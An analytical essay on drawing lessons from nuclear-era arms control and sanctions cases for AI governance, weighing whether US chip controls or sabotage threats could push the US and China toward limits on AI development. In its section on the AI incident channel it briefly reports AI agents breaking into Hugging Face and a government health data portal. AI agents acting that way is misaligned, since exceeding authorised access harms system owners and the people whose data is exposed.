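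The dates also suggest that many of the 1990s agreements had a common cause, probably the end of the Cold War. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. If such agreements were reached independently of one another at a steady average of 8.5 a decade, a decade without any would occur about once in 5,000 decades.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much information linked cases contain. If the outcomes of any two cases have a correlation of ρ, then n cases are worth about

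n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight cases are worth about 2.6. Adding more cases of the same kind would never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

In an extreme case, the eight disputes would be four pairs in which the outcome of the first dispute determined the outcome of the second. Two successes in eight would then amount to one in four, and the earlier range would widen from 0.07–0.60 to 0.05–0.72.

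### Wide and narrow classes

Researchers can get more cases by defining the reference class more broadly. The AI rivalry belongs to many classes, including contests between nuclear-armed powers, contests between industrial economies, and early attempts to govern a new technology. Each class may have a different base rate, and the cases alone do not show which rate to use. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

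A wide class reduces the error that comes from having few cases, but it adds error if its cases differ from the target. If r is the success rate in a class of n independent cases, and d is the difference between that rate and the true rate for the target, the expected squared error is

d² + r(1 − r) ÷ n.

At a success rate of 0.4, a narrow class of five cases that matches the target perfectly has an expected squared error of 0.048. A wide class of 50 cases has an expected squared error of 0.0048 plus d², where d is the difference between its success rate and the target's. The wide class is therefore the better guide unless d is more than about 21 percentage points. If links between the 50 cases make them only as informative as ten independent ones, the wide class is better only when d is below about 15 points.

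An analyst can also use both classes but give the less similar cases less weight. Suppose the narrow class has two successes and three failures, and the wide class has 20 successes in 50 cases. If each wide-class case counts as a tenth of a case, the wide class adds another two successes and three failures. The range is then about 0.17 to 0.69, compared with 0.12 to 0.78 for the narrow class alone. Someone who thinks the wide class is irrelevant can set its weight to zero and see how much the answer changes.

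Nobody can measure d directly because the rate for AI is unknown, so we have to rely on a theory of which features matter. The table compares six candidate classes with the AI rivalry on features that could plausibly change how a government responds to pressure.

| Class and case | Balance of power | Civilian value | Visibility to a rival | Private role | Stage of the technology | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
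| Early control: Baruch Plan, 1946 | One side had the bomb | Mostly a future hope | Low | Contractors worked to state orders | New | Put dangerous work under an international body |
| Peers under threat: missiles in Europe, 1979–87 | Roughly equal | None | Low without inspectors | Firms built missiles for governments | Mature | Remove a class of missile |
| Rising rival: China, 1963–69 | China far weaker | Small | Satellites saw some sites | None in China | Around its first bomb | No clear demand to stop |
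| Industrial rivals: Washington treaty, 1922 | Fairly close | Low for battleships | High | Private yards built many ships | Mature | Scrap battleships and stop building more |
| Technology denial: CoCom, 1949–94 | Two rival blocs | High | Sales partly visible | Exporters had to obey | Old and new | None |
| Sanctions threat between powers: cyber pledge, 2015 | Both large and nuclear-armed | High | Attacks hard to trace | Companies were the victims | Mature | Stop stealing trade secrets |
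| AI rivalry | Both large and nuclear-armed | Very high | Buildings visible, the work inside hidden | Companies lead development | New and changing fast | Halt or limit some AI research |

No row matches the last row in every column. The cyber pledge is closest in who is involved, and the Baruch Plan is closest in the stage of the technology.

### One case from each class

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. Under his plan, no member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the new system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first, and tested its own bomb three years later. Hatz reports that historical work attributes the plan's failure to Soviet suspicion of American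 motives, growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics.

The Baruch Plan is better evidence about how the state behind sees an offer from the leader, as China might see a proposed mutual halt in AI research. It is weak evidence about coercion because Baruch did not threaten Soviet laboratories. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, contrast the plan with the NPT, which they think became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping others from getting the bomb.

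The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that a state will sometimes accept a weaker position than its rivals. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap battleships and limit new ones. Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. In return, the two larger powers promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The other states were also under pressure, because the United States had a large building programme under way that they would have struggled to match.

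Coe and Vaynman argue that the powers managed to limit battleships because the ships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report any serious cheating. The powers also discussed limiting air and land forces, but factories that made civilian aircraft could switch quickly to bombers. Checking limits on these forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how low its military stocks were.

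The treaty and its successor restrained spending on large warships for over a decade, but the powers kept arming in other ways. A limit on the largest data centres might likewise shift effort into algorithms. Coe and Vaynman add that the powers could have made land forces easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have cost far too much, and so might a broad ban on advanced chips.

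In December 1979 NATO announced plans to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe starting in 1983, and offered talks on limiting such missiles on both sides. The Soviet Union, which had been deploying its own SS-20 missiles, walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived. It returned in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Supporters of pressure can fairly argue that the West got rid of the SS-20s by having missiles of its own to trade.

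But the threat had not produced an agreement by the time NATO carried it out, and much else had changed by 1987. In the first round of talks, the Americans asked for inspections anywhere at any time. According to Coe and Vaynman, officials in Washington then realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American secrets. Some called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a cereal factory. American engineers later designed a scanner for the gate of a Soviet missile factory. It could recognise a banned missile by the size of its second stage without revealing much about permitted ones. Soviet political leaders also came to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganisation.

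Vaynman offers a different explanation, based on domestic politics. A government that is almost sure its rival will cheat sees no point in an agreement. Political change in the rival country can make that government less sure, and it may then risk a deal with strict monitoring. In 1987 the United States was dealing with new Soviet leaders, and Moscow was trying to interpret Ronald Reagan's troubles at home. If Vaynman is right, a threat to sabotage AI projects could do harm by convincing a rival that the other side will always be hostile.

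NATO also made a different kind of threat, which was to match Soviet weapons rather than destroy them. The closest AI equivalent would be a threat to build more data centres unless both sides accepted a limit.

American and Soviet leaders each considered using force against China's nuclear programme. In 1963 the American envoy Averell Harriman raised the programme with Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in acting against it. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided in September 1964 against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. In 1969, after fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear sites. The United States gave no encouragement, and the Soviet Union did not attack them.

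China had already begun to prepare for an attack. It moved important industries inland from 1964, and in 1967 it started digging an underground plutonium plant near Fuling, in the mountains of the south-west. It joined the NPT only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power. The case is useful for judging whether a leading state will attack a rising rival, and what the rival may do to protect itself. Neither superpower clearly threatened to attack China unless it stopped its programme, so the case is not a fair test of whether such a threat would work.

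The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is an example of denial without coercion. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies used it to coordinate bans on selling militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc. Members had to agree on what to ban, and companies sometimes ignored the rules. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied equipment that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers.

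CoCom did not tell Moscow what it could do to end the export ban, so its history cannot show whether denying a rival technology makes an agreement more likely. That would require a case in which the suppliers offered to lift the controls in return for a particular concession. CoCom's history can still help estimate how long denial works and how technology leaks, including under today's American controls on chips.

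The 2015 US-Chinese pledge on commercial hacking followed a threat with a clear demand. American officials disclosed that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. Beijing sent a senior security official to Washington, and on 25 September Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets online to help their own companies.

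Security companies did report fewer Chinese break-ins, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the threat of sanctions. That May the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and China was reorganising its armed forces. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. The pledge shows that a threat of sanctions can produce an agreement between these two governments within weeks. However, China gave up little. It could keep its hackers and go on spying for military purposes, and it did not have to admit inspectors.

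### Nuclear precedent alone, or a mixture

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a June 2026 position paper, relies mainly on nuclear precedent for three reasons: nuclear weapons posed dangers on a similar scale, they provide the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on ways to check each other, and people who work on AI already know ideas such as deterrence, which makes the comparison easy to explain. The paper accepts that the comparison is imperfect but says that using several comparisons would have fragmented its argument.

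The long record is the best of these reasons, and Baker's count of verified agreements supports it. But many of those agreements involve the same two countries, so they provide less information than the same number of agreements among different countries would. The similar scale of danger matters if fear of catastrophe makes governments more willing to accept limits, as it would in Coe and Vaynman's model. Familiarity makes nuclear examples useful for teaching but does not make predictions more accurate.

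The same paper lists differences between AI and nuclear weapons that suggest using other classes of comparison cases, including private ownership and fast progress. Nuclear cases vary little in these respects, so they offer little evidence of whether the differences matter. To learn how private ownership changes an agreement, an analyst also needs cases in which companies owned the technology, such as those from the chemical industry.

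Some authors already combine different precedents. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, draw on the nuclear and chemical treaties, export controls and vaccine distribution during the pandemic to design a system that could stop very large training runs. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the fears of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty of a patent race. The model suggests that safety work can sometimes increase danger by encouraging developers to release a less mature system sooner.

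Mixing cases also makes it easier to choose only successes. A designer could combine inspections from the chemical treaty, export controls from the nuclear regime and the speed of a vaccine programme. Each part worked somewhere, but no government has tried them together, and one may interfere with another. For example, export controls could make a rival less willing to admit inspectors. A mixture is more convincing when its author also says where each borrowed part failed.

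A broader set of comparison cases is more likely to include some that bear on a different question. Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states negotiate rules for autonomous weapons without waiting for the great powers. Their model is the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 111 states signed after talks that set a deadline and allowed voting. Because the United States, Russia and China did not sign, the convention is a poor guide to whether Washington and Beijing would limit their own AI projects, though it may be useful for studying how smaller states can create a norm.

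### Which class fits which question

The Baruch Plan and the Washington treaty are the best pair to compare with a proposal that would freeze the present order. In both, a leading state asked others to accept limits. Japan received something in return for accepting second place, while the Soviet Union thought it was being asked to trust an American promise. An AI proposal could be checked by asking what the trailing state would gain on the day it signed.

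The naval talks are also the best guide to limits that rivals can monitor without inspectors. They suggest limiting something large and slow to build, and expecting competition to shift to weapons the agreement doesn't limit. INF is more useful for an agreement that needs inspectors, because its negotiators had to find a check that revealed enough to verify compliance without revealing too much. Neither case involved a technology that companies sell throughout the economy.

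Estimates of how likely a state is to use force should include China in the 1960s alongside Osirak and the other attacks and near-attacks. The Chinese case deserves extra weight when the target is a large country, although China had no nuclear weapons in 1963 and few in 1969. CoCom's export controls are a suitable comparison for questions about delaying a rival. Sanctions on weaker states are relevant to an AI rivalry only where one side depends heavily on the other for something such as chips.

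Comparison cases are hardest to find for the question of whether threats would lead the United States and China to negotiate a limit. The closest are cases in which nuclear-armed rivals used a threat short of attack to seek a limit. These include the INF Treaty and the cyber pledge, but both were chosen partly because they are well-known successes. They also include the failed anti-satellite talks of 1978 and 1979, because the United States was developing its own anti-satellite weapon while it negotiated.

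With a uniform prior, two successes in three cases give a range of about 0.19 to 0.93 for how often agreements follow threats. Even that is too narrow, because nobody has searched systematically for the other failures. The range also doesn't show how many of the agreements were caused by the threats. Neither side threatened to destroy the other's project in any of the three cases, and MAIM depends on that threat.

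## What US–China bargaining over chips and AI already shows

The closest evidence comes from the AI rivalry itself. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since 2022, China has restricted exports of its own, and by late 2026 the two governments were also talking about AI risks. This evidence involves the rivals and technology in question, so it needs no adjustment for the weaker targets or state-owned laboratories of nuclear-era cases. But it covers only two countries over four years. The United States applied pressure by withholding chips rather than threatening data centres, and nothing the two governments have announced limits how capable AI may become.

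### Four years of pressure and talks

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rule also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so a Taiwanese plant could not take over the orders. It defined the restricted chips by how fast they calculated and exchanged data with one another. Nvidia then sold China versions that exchanged data more slowly, and in October 2023 Washington changed the definition to cover them. The rule set no conditions under which China could regain access, which makes it closer to denial than to coercion, like the CoCom export controls of the Cold War.

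China's countermeasures worked more like coercion, because Beijing suspended them in return for a concession. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The next month China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets, electronics and weapons, and President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. By the end of October the two countries had agreed a truce and shelved these measures.

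| Date | Pressure | Talks and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment | – |
| May 2024 | – | Officials discuss AI risks in Geneva |
| November 2024 | – | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US tightens chip controls; China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | – |
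| September–October 2025 | US restricts subsidiaries of blacklisted firms; China announces rare-earth controls | Truce suspends both |
| May 2026 | – | Trump and Xi hold their first summit of the year |
| September 2026 | – | Summit in Washington agrees on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 16–17 November 2026 | US restricts chip shipments to third countries; China threatens countermeasures | – |
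| 19 November 2026 | The US rule takes effect | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| Late November 2026 | US plans new tariffs | China extends its suspension of some mineral export bans |

In September 2026 the two governments published similar accounts of what they had agreed on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House listed the same results but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

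The November rule targeted Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The rule took effect two days later, on the day Trump and Xi met.

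The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. It is unclear whether the round took place or what it produced, so it is not yet evidence for or against any explanation of the earlier events.

### Reporting accidents is not limiting development

The September agreement commits each side to talk and to warn the other about incidents. Keeping these promises would not slow an AI project. The promise to warn is also vague. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster Voice of America that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

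A channel like this could still prevent a crisis. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents accidentally breaking into sensitive American or Chinese systems. Today neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it did not order such an attack. This matters for MAIM because reliable attribution is one of the conditions Wildeford and Delaney find missing. But the channel would help only if the side receiving a denial could check it, since a saboteur could also call an attack an accident.

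US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for Washington, has described slightly larger aims. In a 10 November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) suggests that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A shared rule on release would be closer to a limit, but it would not cover the intelligence recursion that MAIM's advocates fear most, because a company could use its models for research without releasing them.

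The reported result of the Shenzhen meeting concerns military AI. Bessent told an American television channel on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff (2026) reports Bessent's words alongside Xinhua's account, in which Xi said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

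Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described, or Bessent may have read something more specific into a general remark. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. It seems to go further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but a promise about who decides to launch an operation does not limit what AI a country may build.

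Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The day before the announcement, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he objects only to global rules, but the announcement is too vague to count as an agreed limit.

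### Whether pressure blocked agreement

If American pressure makes agreement harder, talks should suffer when Washington increases that pressure. The November rule is a fairly clear test because it came three days before a summit. The summit went ahead, and the Chinese account of it included a promise of more cooperation on AI. American and Chinese officers also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

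This counts against the view that chip controls make all agreement impossible. It is weaker evidence against the view that they make agreement harder, because the leaders had planned the summit since September and cancelling it would have hurt both sides. Xi also had a reason to be friendly. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop a spiral of further export controls and saw Trump as its best hope of doing so. Pressure may therefore have made Beijing more polite without making it more willing to accept a limit on AI.

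Chinese complaints do suggest some distrust. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accuses Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports, though it supports more dialogue. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that on 1 December the commerce ministry again accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese AI. These are public statements by an interested party, and China has not said that it would accept a limit on AI development if the chip controls ended.

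The clearest public refusal of limits came from the United States, the side applying the pressure. After the September summit, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said others wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and he put the lead at a year or more. Epoch AI estimates an average lead of seven months. Trump has an obvious motive to exaggerate the lead, but if he believes it is long, he has less reason to share or restrain the technology.

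Trump's reason is more convincing against a permanent cap than against a temporary halt. If both countries agreed never to go beyond the level that American models had already reached, China would reach that level seven months later, on Epoch's average, and the American lead would disappear. A temporary halt by both would preserve the lead, so a negotiator who wanted to answer Trump's objection could start by proposing one.

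Export controls could also make a limit less likely without creating any distrust in Beijing. Washington restricts chips partly to preserve its lead, and Trump gives that lead as his reason for refusing limits. The more successful the controls are, the less reason he may see to negotiate.

However, a long lead does not make every agreement less likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thinks Trump's confidence gives him more freedom to approve talks. Chan still considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, sees an obstacle on the Chinese side too, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both are right, the two governments can easily discuss accidents while each still hopes to win the race.

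### Whether pressure produced agreement

The truce of October 2025 is the best case for saying that coercion worked. China restricted rare earth exports, and within weeks the United States suspended an export control on Chinese companies. The United States needed the minerals, just as the governments in Miller's study of nuclear sanctions needed American trade and troops. But Trump was also threatening tariffs, so each side could claim to have coerced the other.

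The concessions were also unusually easy to make. Each government suspended a measure it had just announced, could see whether the other did the same, and could restore its own if the other cheated. A halt in AI research would have none of these advantages, because a company might never recover the lost months and a violation could be hard to see. The truce shows that the two governments can bargain quickly over the measures they use to pressure each other, but not that they would give up progress in AI.

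China tried again in November 2026, this time with a clear demand, and Washington did not withdraw the rule. Restricting minerals again would have been China's most powerful response. Mukherjee reports in *How the US and China are pursuing policies* that China instead extended its suspension of export bans on some minerals, three days before the suspension was due to end. But it kept the licensing system that would let it cut supplies at short notice.

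The threat of retaliation may have had more influence on measures Washington had not yet taken. Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits before going to Shenzhen, and China has warned it would retaliate over major issues such as a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Such an influence would fit the usual expectation that deterrence is easier than compellence. But Trump gave a more ordinary reason for holding back: "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." His cabinet was also divided over how hard to press Beijing.

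The case is weaker for the AI agreement than for the truce. Washington did get something it had asked for, since it proposed a notification mechanism in September and Bessent concentrated on the channel in the meetings before the summit. But a government that gives way under pressure usually expects relief, and China faced tighter chip controls seven weeks after agreeing to the channel. Trump suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, but he did not mention anything China would have to do to get them.

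Even without pressure, both governments also had a good reason to want the channel. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal. A similar accident between the United States and China could look like an attack. Neither country had to give up much to reduce that risk, so fear of accidents explains the channel at least as well as chip controls do.

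### Whether the two ran separately

A third possibility is that chip controls and AI talks had little effect on each other. Bessent comes close to saying this when he argues that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen or in China's account of the meeting. The talks continued in the same week that the controls tightened.

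The AI talks are unlikely to be completely separate from trade bargaining because of how they are arranged. China's commerce ministry said that the September discussion of AI took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the discussion, and officials used the same round to discuss tariffs and an extension of the truce. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue might lose its negotiators and its scheduled meetings. Trump's decision to delay tougher chip limits also suggests that talks affected pressure, so looking only at how pressure affects talks would miss part of the relationship.

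The sequence provides only limited evidence about which of the three explanations is right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader starts by giving each explanation a probability of one-third, and thinks the chance of seeing an incident channel alongside continuing chip controls is 30 per cent if pressure blocks agreement and 60 per cent under each of the other two. The probability that pressure blocks agreement then falls to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 20 per cent. The other two rise to 40 per cent each, so they remain equally likely.

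We can infer even less from this evidence about limits on development. A reader who thinks pressure blocks such limits could still expect the two governments to agree on something as undemanding as an incident channel. If that reader puts the chance of such an agreement at 55 per cent instead of 30, the evidence lowers the probability that pressure blocks limits only from 33 to 31 per cent.

### Tariffs, friendship and elections

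Other events, most obviously the trade dispute, could have affected both the pressure and the AI talks. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and the two governments were still working out how to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. A government that wanted to protect the trade talks had a reason both to agree to something on AI and to avoid new export controls. An analyst who compared quiet months with tense ones might then attribute an AI agreement to low pressure when the trade talks had produced it.

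The leaders' relationship could have a similar effect. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any other leader as president. According to CNA, Trump told him that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. If he is right, agreements they reach under pressure may be poor evidence of how their successors would act. A promise that depends on who is in office also gives poor assurance, as Iran found when the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018.

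Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. CNA quotes James Chen, a scholar of diplomacy in Taipei, who thinks Trump badly needed a success after those losses. If he is right, that need would have made an agreement in Shenzhen more likely whatever the chip rule did. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, says the result also made Trump less able to keep his promises. She thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China probably made AI safety talks less likely too, partly because Beijing could see the Americans fighting among themselves and did not know whom to talk to.

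The scandal both strengthened the case for tighter chip controls and made talks harder, so if the AI dialogue now stalled, observers could blame the new controls for damage the scandal had done. The trade talks and Trump's need for a success, by contrast, may have hidden any harm from the controls by keeping the dialogue going. Nobody can work out the net effect from three summits between the same two leaders.

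January 2027 could provide a better test. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the new Congress to bring more retaliation between the two countries. If Congress tightened chip controls while the trade truce held and Trump and Xi remained on good terms, a change in the AI talks would be easier to attribute to the controls. If the truce lapsed in the same month, observers couldn't tell whether the lapse or the controls had caused the change.

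### Withholding chips and threatening sabotage

Even a clear result about chip controls would not apply directly to MAIM, because none of the measures in this sequence threatened to damage a data centre or corrupt a model. A country that loses access to American chips keeps the ones it has, and its suppliers can resume sales once the US government issues licences. Sabotage would destroy something the country already owned, and the country might not know who had done it.

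Chip controls and threats of sabotage also encourage different defences. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it may buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own chip industry. Every Chinese chip that replaces an American one reduces what Washington can threaten to withhold or offer to sell. Fear of sabotage gives a country a reason to hide its data centres and keep inspectors out, as Iran has done. Threats of sabotage could therefore prevent a verified agreement that might still be possible under chip controls.

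Threats of sabotage could also succeed where chip controls have not. China can replace American chips over time, but it might have no quick way to replace a ruined data centre, so a credible threat could give it a stronger reason to bargain. Events since 2022 don't rule this out. A public threat by one government against the other's AI projects would provide better evidence if it came with a clear demand and a record of what happened to the talks afterwards. If the threat were private, outsiders might attribute a concession to the leaders' friendship when it was actually due to fear.

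## Two transfers worked from start to finish

Two findings from the nuclear record seem to bear directly on AI. One is that the prospect of sanctions keeps some states from starting a weapons programme, while sanctions rarely stop a programme already under way. The other is that attacks on nuclear sites end inspections and harden the target's terms. The same six steps can test either finding:

1. State the finding, with the cases and dates behind it.
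2. Split it into population, treatment, outcome and context, and set the AI counterpart beside each part.
3. Mark the differences that could change the effect, and say which way each one pushes.
4. Choose the reference classes before calculating anything.
5. Give a range, or only a direction if the evidence supports no more.
6. Name the evidence that would change the answer.

The four parts in step 2 are also the four dimensions of external validity in Egami and Hartman's *Elements of External Validity* (2023).

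### Sanctions on new and existing programmes

In Miller's study, sanctions stopped three of 22 weapons programmes already under way. His findings on states that never began one are more encouraging. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, a profile written when he had just finished his doctorate, reports that nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple had done so since. The NPT and export controls may partly explain that drop.

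Step 2 is to check which states each part of the finding applies to. The United States and China already build frontier AI, so the discouraging half applies to them. The encouraging half could apply to states that have not begun building it and depend on American chips, possibly including the United Arab Emirates. According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, the UAE spent years persuading American officials to sell it the best chips.

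The treatment is harder to match. In the 1970s Congress threatened to punish states that took certain steps towards a bomb, but Washington has made no comparable threat against states that start a frontier AI project. The nearest thing is the chip rule of November 2026, which depends on who uses the computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies, among others, more than a set amount of computing. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that amount at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

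The rule also contains something closer to the threats Miller studied. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Washington could respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. But this threat is against helping China, so a government could comply fully and still train its own frontier model.

The outcome raises a further problem, which is what "starting" means for a technology with so many uses. Nuclear researchers can separate civilian work from weapons work fairly well. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022), Miller counts a state as having an energy programme if it generates electricity from reactors or is building reactors to do so, and keeps the word proliferation for seeking or acquiring weapons. A state can therefore run reactors for decades without starting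 a weapons programme. AI has no agreed line of this kind, and the choice of line decides which half of the finding applies:

| What counts as starting | Who has started | Half that applies to the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Buying large numbers of advanced chips | Many states | Discouraging |
| Training a frontier model | The US, China and perhaps a few others | Discouraging |
| Letting AI systems do AI research with full autonomy | Probably nobody | Encouraging, but only if they depend on the state making the threat |

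MAIM's advocates would draw the line at autonomous research, so they could argue that the encouraging half of Miller's finding applies to the two main rivals. The outcome would match the one Miller studied, since the forbidden step still lies ahead, but the rivals differ from his restrained states, which needed American trade, aid or troops. A company could also hand research over to AI systems gradually, leaving no clear moment at which a government decided to start.

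The chip rule shows how officials can base a restriction on how chips are used instead of who owns them. According to National Law Review, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can come under the licence requirement if the centre later rents them to restricted customers. Officials might be able to define "starting" autonomous research by use as well, but someone would have to see what the chips were doing.

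The third step is to identify the differences that matter. China and the United States depend on each other much less than South Korea depended on Washington, which makes a threat less likely to work, although China still wants American chips. Both governments also expect pressure, and in Miller's account, imposed sanctions work mainly when they surprise the target. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observes that Trump often restricts technology, or threatens to, before meeting Chinese leaders, so another restriction would probably not surprise Beijing much.

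A demand to limit AI could, however, be easier to accept. A state with a nuclear weapons programme had to give up the whole programme, usually alone, whereas a limit on AI could be narrow and bind both sides.

Assurance may be a further difference, but it is easy to overstate. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, argues that Washington has repeatedly punished adversaries even when they limited their nuclear programmes, and that this makes its sanctions less useful. China's foreign ministry made a related complaint that the chip rule violated understandings between the two countries. But the think tank's examples are Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya, all targets in the nuclear record. Their doubts have already affected the historical success rate, so only China's distrust beyond theirs would justify adjusting that rate.

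In step 4, the narrow reference class is Miller's 22 cases of sanctions on a running programme, of which 14 per cent succeeded. A wider class is threats between states in general, of which about 30 per cent succeeded in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. The success rate was also 30 per cent for the ten nuclear threats that Downes and Glaser studied, but this adds little support because the two lists share events such as the Cuban missile crisis.

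The two starting rates are compatible. With a uniform prior, three successes in 22 cases give a range of about 5 to 34 per cent, which includes the other rate of 30 per cent.

Step 5: the range. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If P is the starting rate and k is the factor by which a difference multiplies the odds, the adjusted rate is

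kP ÷ (1 − P + kP).

At a starting rate of 30 per cent, the odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Halving the odds gives a rate of about 18 per cent, and doubling them gives about 46 per cent. Adjusting the odds keeps the rate below 100 per cent, whereas doubling a rate of 60 per cent would give 120 per cent.

Suppose that low dependence halves the odds and that a narrow, mutual demand doubles them. Both factors are judgements, since no data set supplies them, and another analyst could reasonably say that the first cuts the odds to a third or that the second triples them.

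| | Starting at 14% | Starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds halved for low dependence | 7% | 18% |
| No adjustment | 14% | 30% |
| Odds doubled for a narrow, mutual demand | 24% | 46% |

The 7 per cent figure should be dropped because it comes from counting low dependence twice. Miller attributes the low success rate to most of the states that Washington actually sanctioned depending little on it, so the rate should not be halved because China also depends little on the United States. The remaining figures run from 14 to 46 per cent.

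The starting rate affects the result most. Lowering it from 30 to 14 per cent cuts the odds by almost two-thirds, more than either adjustment does. People who disagree about the result should therefore first discuss whether China under pressure resembles the isolated governments in Miller's cases or the much more varied targets in Sechser and Fuhrmann's. That question matters much more than whether low dependence should halve the odds or cut them by 40 per cent.

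The effect of pressure is the difference between these chances of success and the chance without pressure. If the United States and China had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing a limit without pressure, the effect would range from −6 to +26 percentage points, so the nuclear record would not show whether pressure makes a limit more or less likely.

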